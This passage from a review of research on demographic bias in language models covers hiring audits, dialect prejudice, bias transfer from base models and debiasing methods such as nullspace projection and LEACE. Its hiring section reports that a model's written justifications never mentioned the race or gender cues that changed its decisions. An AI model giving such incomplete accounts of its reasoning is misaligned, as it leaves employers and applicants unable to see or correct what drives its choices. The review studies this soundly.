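The result depended on how common the names were. To imitate the US population, the researchers had chosen White-associated names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black-associated ones. When they used equally frequent names, Black-associated names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and White-associated names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have favoured common names more than White-associated ones. An employer that used such a model could still disadvantage Black applicants, because their names are rarer on average, but anyone who tested only the first set of names would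 misidentify the cause.

The experiment also makes the effect of a name easier to detect than it would be in practice. The pool contained dozens of copies of every CV, differing only in name, so a tiny change in similarity could decide which copies of a borderline CV made the top 10%. Among real applicants, differences in experience would often matter more. The three models were closely related. All derived from Mistral-7B, and one was a further-trained version of another.

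*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) extends the method beyond gender by also varying clues to age, place of residence, language and disability. The test uses a small embedding model fine-tuned on matched jobs and CVs, which is closer to a commercial product than a general-purpose model is. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* warns that audits often compare models by a single average similarity, without checking whether the difference between models is larger than sampling noise.

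### Does bias in the base model predict bias in the classifier?

An organisation that builds a classifier usually starts from a model someone else has trained. A test of that base model would be useful if it could predict how fair the classifier would be. The idea behind such a test is that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into a fine-tuned model's decisions and cause harm there, which *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls the bias transfer hypothesis.

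The hypothesis concerns stereotypes, which are different from leakage. A base model might associate "surgeon" equally with men and women and still encode the gender of everyone described in a text. In the hiring example, the representation only needed to reveal the applicant's group, not associate either group with being a good employee.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in systems trained on them. They strengthened or weakened the stereotypes in a set of embeddings and measured the result with Caliskan and colleagues' association test. They then trained a system on the embeddings and measured how its errors differed between groups. They found no reliable correlation between the two measurements across hundreds of models, two languages and two tasks.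 The main exception was a moderate positive correlation for one of the two types of embedding when the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

The two measurements may have correlated poorly because they covered different stereotypes. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. Even for pronouns, an association score of zero did not guarantee a fair system, since embeddings with that score still led to a difference of about 0.1 in F1.

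The choice of test data matters for newer models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task when researchers calculated both from the same dataset, and found almost no correlation when the measure came from a different dataset (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on the biographies and found that some stereotype measures correlated strongly with the classifiers' bias and others much less, though five models are too few to be conclusive. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that different measures of a model's associations can give conflicting results, and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

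### How fine-tuning labels can outweigh the base model

Steed and colleagues altered a base model, RoBERTa, before fine-tuning it to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. They added noise to its word vectors, applied a standard method for reducing its stereotypes, or replaced its weights with random ones to remove all pretraining.

Skipping pretraining or reducing stereotypes made little difference to the gaps in how accurately the classifier identified men and women in each occupation. The gaps in the model without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those in the pretrained model, so most of the pattern must have come from the fine-tuning data. After the stereotype reduction, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly.

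In a regression, the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data accounted for nearly all of the correlation (0.43) between stereotypes in the unmodified base model and the gaps. A base model's stereotypes can predict a classifier's bias without causing it, because the pretraining and fine-tuning texts reflect the same society and so contain similar imbalances. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) ran similar tests and also found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias.

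Fine-tuning can override a stereotype because it adjusts the model to fit the labels. Suppose a base model associates accountancy with men, but an employer has favoured women over equally qualified men. A classifier that scored men higher would fit the employer's records badly, so training would reduce that preference and eventually reverse it. With enough consistent labels, the base model's original association has little effect on the classifier's scores. In hiring, the labels usually record employers' own choices, whether or not those choices were fair. The benchmark in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for instance, counts a candidate as successful if the employer offered an on-site interview or a job.

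The base model matters more where the labels provide little information. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment containing identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data, the pretrained model's pattern of errors hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.93). The model had apparently learned from web text that such words often appear in insults. In a model without pretraining, the original pattern disappeared.

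Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data, but the gaps stayed almost the same. The share of women may therefore be a proxy for something else, such as differences in how men's and women's biographies describe the same work. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) likewise found that word counts could not explain a change in a model's gender associations during post-training, because words referring to women outnumbered those referring to men by only 7.7% in the fine-tuning text.

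Changing a base model may still help in some cases. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one task with an added penalty for bias, then on another task without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, the first step could reduce bias in the second task. Their own experiments also allowed every weight in the model to change. If an engineer freezes the base model and trains only a small classifier on top, as Zhang and colleagues did, the training labels can change how the classifier uses the representation but not the representation itself.

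When an employer only prompts a model, no new labels override what the model has already learned. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* tested Mistral, Falcon and other models, and found that gender bias in the base model carried over to its prompted answers, in contrast to the earlier results for fine-tuning.

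## Decisions by prompted language models about applicants and writers

Audits of hiring by prompted language models differ on how large any preference between groups is, and sometimes on which group it favours. Several found that models favour women and Black candidates when a name or a form identifies them. But in studies of dialect, models judged people more harshly when they wrote in African American English.

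### Résumés in simple and realistic tests

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well it works to tell a model not to discriminate when screening job applicants. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or White man or woman. The models then decided whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

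In a simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points across the experiments, and 15 for some individual combinations of model, company and instruction.

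Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, but it came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The diversity passage on Meta's careers page might have explained this direction, but deleting it made little difference. Details from Palantir, a data-analysis company, produced gaps in the same direction. However, every prompt included the instructions against discrimination, which may have drawn the models' attention to race and gender.

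Part of the contrast between the simple and realistic tests may come from how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, so no group could do much better than another. In the realistic test, they accepted 40% to 83%. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution and Black candidates score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, the gap in acceptance rates is about 2 percentage points when the model accepts 95% of candidates and 8 points when it accepts half.

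This can't explain the full increase in Mistral's gap. Its acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, which under the same assumptions would widen a 2-point gap to less than 4 points. The observed gap was 11 points, so the added details seem to have strengthened the preference as well as making it easier to see.

### Colleges, stated reasons and an edit to the hidden states

Removing names did not prevent the gaps. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that this preference may reflect something about the colleges other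 than race.

In the conditions with significant demographic gaps, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' justifications for their decisions. The researchers also examined the longer reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the demographic cue changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

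One of these résumés described about twenty years of IT work, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it cited the lack of recent experience at a technology company and recommended rejection. An employer who read only one of these explanations would see an ordinary judgement about experience. But if the model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no demographic influence to mention.

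Karvonen and Marks then used a separate set of artificial scenarios to find one direction in the hidden states that distinguished Black from White people and another that distinguished women from men. While the model read a résumé, they moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

The edit also reduced the preference for historically Black colleges, even though the race direction was not derived from colleges. This is good evidence that the models linked those colleges with race and that the link affected their decisions. The edit moves a model's internal state to the midpoint between two groups, which is a milder intervention than the steering in the mortgage experiment, so it is less likely to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

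The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic test, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. This increase looks too large to come mainly from correcting bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of Black women would have increased the average by only about 12 points. The edit probably made Gemma more lenient in general.

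The test had no detailed job descriptions and covered only one field of work, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in other hiring.

### Hiring before and after alignment training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested how post-training, which they call alignment, affects hiring decisions. Each of 29 models made 70,800 choices between two candidates with invented résumés, across 177 US occupations. The candidates differed in their qualifications, and each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each demographic attribute and each qualification affected the choices.

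The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. The 13% difference means that, between a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53% of the time and the man 47%.

The researchers could also test the base versions (before post-training) of ten post-trained models. They report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects in the base models were tiny. The table converts the regression results into the chance of beating an otherwise identical rival, and into the number of years of education that would have the same effect.

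| Candidate and rival | Chance of winning, base | Chance of winning, aligned | Worth in years of education, base | Worth in years of education, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The base models chose almost at random, so neither qualifications nor demographics had much effect. Alignment made the models respond more to both, and the weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%. The advantages of women and Black candidates hardly grew relative to the weight on a year of education, but they grew by about half relative to the weight on technology skills, which rose least. The disability penalty shrank relative to every qualification in the study, but alignment still lowered a disabled applicant's chance of being chosen over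 an equally qualified rival.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fared worst because it is less prominent in alignment data. Of the safety examples used to train Olmo-3, an open model, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but the researchers did not retrain the model on changed data to see whether the penalty disappeared.

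Researchers changed one label on the first candidate's résumé, such as "male" to "female", and measured whether the last token's hidden state moved towards the answer that selects this candidate. In the larger Olmo-3 model, alignment hardly changed this movement in the early layers. In deeper layers it shifted the movement in favour of women and Black candidates, and by the last layer also slightly against disabled candidates. The last-layer result adds little evidence beyond the model's choices, because the model computes its choice directly from that layer's hidden state. The models did not need to infer these attributes, because the résumés stated them.

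### Very small effects under provocation

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, one of them open-weight, reached a more reassuring result. It began with a positive control, checking that the models rated better candidates higher. Without this check, a model that ignored the résumés would appear unbiased, as the base models in the alignment study nearly would.

Later tests in the audit used weaker candidates, a looser prompt and employers' language about cultural fit to try to provoke bias. The effects of race and gender were very small and stayed small. Models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the audit had constructed the résumés, and only a modest preference remained when the prompt was casual. The open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

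### Why the audits disagree

The audits' results differ partly because they measure different things. Karvonen and Marks counted interviews, while Wang and colleagues made the model choose between two people, which reveals even a slight preference when the candidates are evenly matched. On a rating scale, the result can depend on the cut-off. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often received at least a 4. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and real differences in qualifications could explain some of them.

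Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application to separate qualifications from demographics, using names and other details that suggested different races and genders. Eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. A later version of the study covered 11 models. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the differences were often only a few percentage points and may reflect overcorrection in post-training. The alignment study's comparison with base models supports that explanation.

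Averaging over men and women can also hide racial gaps that run in opposite directions. In an audit described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points above White men, White women 0.223 above them and Black men 0.303 below them. The average scores of Black and White candidates differ by only about 0.07 points, because Black men scored well below White men but Black women scored above White women. Testing only men's names would therefore suggest that the model favoured White candidates, and testing only women's names would suggest that it favoured Black candidates.

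Results also depend on how the model is given a person's race and gender. Wang and colleagues stated them, but most other audits used hints, which have no effect if the model doesn't pick them up. The kind of system also affects the results. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mostly favoured White-associated names, but they ranked CVs by similarity instead of answering a prompt.

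A company's description of its culture produced large gaps in one study, while language about cultural fit produced almost none in another. This difference is harder to explain. The two studies used different models, résumés and wording. Newer models may be less biased, or the particular company texts may have mattered. Running both sets of prompts on the same models and résumés, and reporting acceptance rates alongside the gaps, would help separate these explanations.

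### People judged by their dialect

African American English is a dialect with its own grammatical rules, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models judge its speakers differently when nobody mentions race. The paper adapts the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners rate speakers of two languages or dialects from recordings.

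The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The association of an adjective x with African American English is

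q(x) = average of log [p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standardized American English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the African American English version of every tweet and 1% after the other version, q is log 2, or about 0.69. A positive q means that the model associates the word more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These are less controlled, but more realistic because dialect and topic are correlated in real life. The main results combine the two sets.

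"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested which adjectives language models associate with speakers of African American English. It covered 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and took the adjectives from surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. For GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the five adjectives most associated with African American English were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Overall, the models' associations were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in the surveys. When the prompt named race instead of using dialect, GPT-4's top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious".

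This contrast suggests that the models probably did not infer that a writer was Black and then apply whatever they associated with the word "Black". If they had, the dialect would have produced positive adjectives in GPT-4 as well. The contrast may also explain why an audit that uses names could find a preference for Black candidates while a test of dialect finds a penalty. An applicant who benefits from their name could still be penalised for the way their covering letter is written.

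In Hofmann and colleagues' tests of decisions, the models associated African American English less with occupations in general, and least with jobs that usually need a degree, such as psychologist and professor. Occupations more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, but in GPT-3.5 this relationship was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4.

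In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose statements were in African American English and 62.1% of those whose statements were in Standardized American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English statements and 22.8% of cases with Standardized American English statements.

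Neither larger size nor training with human feedback reduced language models' negative associations with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in the dialect better but had stronger negative associations with it. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 (most negative) to 2 (most positive), the adjectives the models associated with African Americans when the group was named rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while those they associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1.

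### Meaning, register and artificial trials

The first objection is that the translations may not mean quite the same as the originals. In African American English, "I be so happy" means the speaker is habitually happy, which "I am so happy" does not make clear. Small differences like this are unlikely to make a writer seem dirty or lazy, but differences in topic between the unrelated tweets could affect the model's judgments much more.

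A more serious objection is that a model might be reacting to the tweets' informality. The tweets contain spellings such as "cus" and "feelin", which the translations replace with standard ones. Models in Van Koevering and Field's study similarly seemed to react to hedging rather than to the user's gender.

Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of African American English separately, including the habitual "be" and the omission of "is" and "are". Each feature produced stereotypical associations, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They also found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard English could not adequately explain the results. Informal spelling may therefore account for some of the effect, but not all of it.

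The trials were also highly artificial. The statements were ordinary tweets, such as a remark about a bad dream, and no court would decide a case from them. The researchers chose this set-up to test whether dialect could influence a decision when there was no real evidence. Dialect might matter less when the case file contains many relevant facts.

The researchers adjusted the conviction and sentencing rates for how likely each answer was without any statement. Suppose a model gives "death" a probability of 1% with no statement and 1.2% after reading one, while "life" falls from 99% to 98.8%. The adjusted decision is "death" because its probability rose while that of "life" fell, although the model would still answer "life". The 27.7% is therefore not the share of defendants whom the models would sentence to death if asked directly. The difference between the dialects is still evidence that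 dialect shifted the probabilities.

### Dialect in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test with the same 2,019 pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated the tweets separately, the standard versions got better ratings on nearly every trait. The researchers measured each difference with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

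The effect was strongest for traits that describe the writing. For articulation, d was 0.59 to 0.69, while for determination it was below 0.2. This supports the objection about register, especially as the prompts asked the models to rate the tweet's content rather than its author. But the models also rated the standard versions as more intelligent, which is harder to justify when two tweets say the same thing.

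The differences grew when a model saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (d) rose by about 52%, and the effect became large for every trait except determination. This matters for hiring because a system may compare applicants directly. But other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

Naming the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons made the differences larger in DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who had found much more favourable associations when they stated race. But the tests differ, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a text the model could read. *Aligning to What?* (2025) contradicts Hofmann and colleagues more directly. It used the same general method and found that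 every model it tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named their race.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate racial identity from the prestige of a dialect. They tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each written in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality and race, but Nigerian Standard English is the language of formal education and many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts concerned a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "messy".

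All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and the penalty was largest for Pidgin. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when judging tenants, but penalised it when judging neighbours, and more so when judging roommates. If they had reacted only to a Black or Nigerian identity, they should have penalised both Nigerian varieties in every setting. Abdullah and Orji conclude that identity and prestige both matter. Formality might also explain some of the pattern, since a formal sentence may suit a rental application better than a message to a future roommate.

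The Nigerian sentences may be less natural than the American ones because a language model wrote them, though two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. The study also measured word probabilities rather than decisions. Its results and the ratings in the other 2026 study show that the associations persist in newer models, but neither study repeated the trials or the job assignments.

### Topics and identity in real conversations

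Earlier research found that a user's conversation with a chatbot can change the advice it gives afterwards. For example, chatbots recommended lower salaries for non-white users. In June 2026, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* examined whether models were inferring the user's demographics or reacting to the conversation's topic.

The study used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a collection with participants in 75 countries, and 26,521 from a second collection with participants in India and the United States. All participants had reported their demographics. The researchers added unrelated questions to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor about a symptom. The questions covered salaries, medicine, law, politics and public benefits, with 50 in each area. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered them.

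Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most two of the 50 answers differed. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

The models also had little success inferring users' attributes. When Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, guessed seven attributes from the PRISM conversations, it did better than always choosing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. This result and the low probe scores for Llama and Gemma make it less likely that accurate guesses about identity drove the advice.

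The researchers then used regressions to predict the advice from the users' demographics, the conversation's topic, emotional tone and readability, and many other features. Topic was generally the best predictor. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. The next table gives the average difference in the salaries Gemma recommended between pairs of PRISM conversations.

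| | Users from the same group | Users from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The difference between two users' salary recommendations was $173 to $194 larger if they discussed different topics, and $4 to $25 larger if they belonged to different groups. But even two users from the same group who discussed the same topic received recommendations almost $1,500 apart. PRISM has only 22 broad topics, so finer distinctions might explain more of the difference. In the second collection, which has 560 specific topics, the regression accounted for about 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations.

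The topics users discuss can still lead models to treat groups differently. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps to explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about animals and pets, and the models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor to people who had talked about them. A model whose medical advice depends on whether users have talked about pets would give different advice to people on different continents, even if it did not represent where they live.

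The share of the gap between groups that comes from topic is less certain. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic attributes by only about 15%, but the true share could be larger because the regressions already included counts of words related to certain topics. The rest could come from other features of the conversations or from some inference about the user. Telling the model not to base advice on the user's characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions, which would make sense if much of the effect did not depend on those characteristics.

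The design may also understate differences between groups in ordinary use. In about three quarters of the conversations in the second collection, participants started from a prompt the organisers had written. People who choose their own topics would probably differ more by age, country and income, and their later questions would often continue the same subject.

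## Removing demographic information and what removal guarantees

An organisation that doesn't want its decisions to depend on race or gender can intervene at four points.

| Where | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Software deletes names, pronouns and other cues | Proxies remain |
| Prompt | An instruction tells the model to ignore the attribute | The model may not comply, or may change in other ways |
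| Representation | A formula removes the attribute from the hidden states | The guarantee may cover only some kinds of classifier |
| Decision rule | Each group gets its own cut-off | Someone must know each applicant's group |

A customer of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its hidden states, which rules out the third option.

### Redacting the text

Redaction leaves proxies in the text. When Karvonen and Marks tested anonymised résumés, college affiliations still produced racial gaps. Suppose an applicant's name multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by 50, and the rest of the résumé multiplies them by another 10. Starting from even odds, deleting the name lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 91%.

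*Null It Out* lets us compare redacting a text with editing its representation. After deleting names and pronouns from biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.71 between the share of women in an occupation and women's advantage over men in being classified correctly. *Null It Out* left the biographies intact and instead removed gender from their summed word embeddings, which lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.43. Occupation prediction accuracy also fell, from 78.1% to 73.0%.

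Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, propose more selective redaction for chatbots. A detector finds explicit statements of identity in a question, and a language model judges whether the answer depends on them. "I am a senior citizen" might matter in a question about vaccinations but not in one about the capital of Australia. The software deletes the irrelevant statements before the chatbot answers. An optional last step adapts the tone to the user and checks that the answer's meaning stays the same.

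The researchers tested this on three models by adding statements of 18 identities to benchmark questions. They measured how far a model's score for each identity was from its average over all 18. The table gives this distance in points, averaged across the three models.

| What the benchmark measures | No remedy | Instruction to ignore identity | Selective redaction | Reduction from redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
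| Truthfulness | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 77% |
| General knowledge | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |
| Handling of ambiguous questions | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 73% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 57% |

Most of the improvement in general knowledge came from one model, gpt-oss-20B. The large reductions are unsurprising, because deleting the identity statement makes the 18 versions of a question almost identical. The method detects only explicit statements, so it doesn't solve the harder problem of proxies such as dialect or hobbies.

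### Telling the model to ignore race

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) compared instructions with edits to hidden states in two small open-weight models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models judged invented applications to 20 US universities and for 40 kinds of job. Each university application gave the applicant's grade average and the number of student activities and strong recommendation letters. Each job application gave years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The applicants' names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

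Gemma admitted 62% of the university applicants with White-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names. LLaMA preferred Asian and Latino applicants, and its hiring rates for Asian and White applicants differed by more than 25 percentage points. The researchers had searched for prompts that produced racial differences, so these gaps don't show how common such differences are.

Their bias score compares four decisions on each application, made with the same qualifications but a name from a different group each time. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes and 0 for no), multiplied by 100 and averaged over all applications. An application scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43 if one differs and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.5 for admissions therefore means that 27% to 31% of the applications got different answers depending on the name.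 Some of these differences may reflect the particular names rather than race, since two White-associated names could also get different answers.

The next table shows how acceptance rates changed, in percentage points, when Nguyen and Tan added an instruction to the admissions prompt.

| Instruction | Gemma's bias score | Change in Gemma's acceptance rate | LLaMA's bias score | Change in LLaMA's acceptance rate |
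|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 14.20 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | −25.2 | 0.87 | +47.1 |
| Do not discriminate, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | −13.4 | 0.05 | +47.6 |
| It is very important that demographics do not influence the decision | 5.49 | −51.6 | 0.00 | +47.7 |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | −55.4 | 16.52 | +27.9 |

The models that scored zero did so by rejecting or accepting everyone, so their scores are not a success. Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions also failed in larger models, which follow instructions better, once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer.

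### Removing directions until linear probes fail

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until linear probes fail. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so later steps don't undo earlier ones. Elazar and colleagues later used this method for amnesic probing.

In an older approach, researchers chose by hand which directions to remove, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this hid the bias without removing it, as *Null It Out* recounts. Afterwards, "nurse" and "receptionist" might each be equally close to "he" and "she" but still be close to each other. A classifier trained on the original gender associations of a few words could therefore recover those of their neighbours.

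*Null It Out* repeated these tests after 35 rounds of its own procedure. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. Ten rounds reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions reduced it only to 80.7%. After all 35, it was 49.3%. The two sets of words no longer formed separate clusters, but an occupation's original gender association still correlated with those of its nearest neighbours at 0.73, down from 0.85. Some of that correlation may be harmless, because "chemist" will stay near other scientific occupations as long as the vectors reflect its meaning.

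A small neural network could still recover the gender association of 85.0% of the words. The procedure removes only what linear classifiers can use.

Repeated removal can also remove a lot of useful information. For BERT's representations of the biographies, *Null It Out* trained 300 probes in succession. The typical gap in accuracy between men and women within an occupation fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing just the direction from one group's mean to the other's protected word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds and changed them less.

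### Making the group means equal

*LEACE* explains why a single step can be enough. It proves that a representation is guarded against linear classifiers exactly when every group has the same mean representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's mean. If the means are equal, each classifier has the same average score for every group, so it cannot reduce its loss by using the representation. If the means differ, a classifier can reduce its loss by giving slightly higher scores in the direction of the difference.

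Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, the method, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the direction that separates the groups, and finally reverses the rescaling. For two groups, this gives

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together.

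A model might represent each job applicant with two numbers. The first is +1 for applicants with bookkeeping experience and −1 for those without. The second equals the first plus 1 for women and the first minus 1 for men, so it mixes experience with gender. If all four combinations of experience and gender are equally common, the women's mean is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1).

| Applicant | Original | Second number set to 0 | LEACE |
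|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with experience | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman without experience | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man with experience | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man without experience | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make men and women with the same experience indistinguishable. But setting the second number to 0 also deletes its information about experience, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE uses the first number to calculate the part of the second that comes from gender and removes only that part, so the average squared change is 1.

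After LEACE was applied to BERT's representations of the biographies, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. When the researchers retrained the occupation classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. This reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, although the representations were the same.

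### Equal means with a curved boundary

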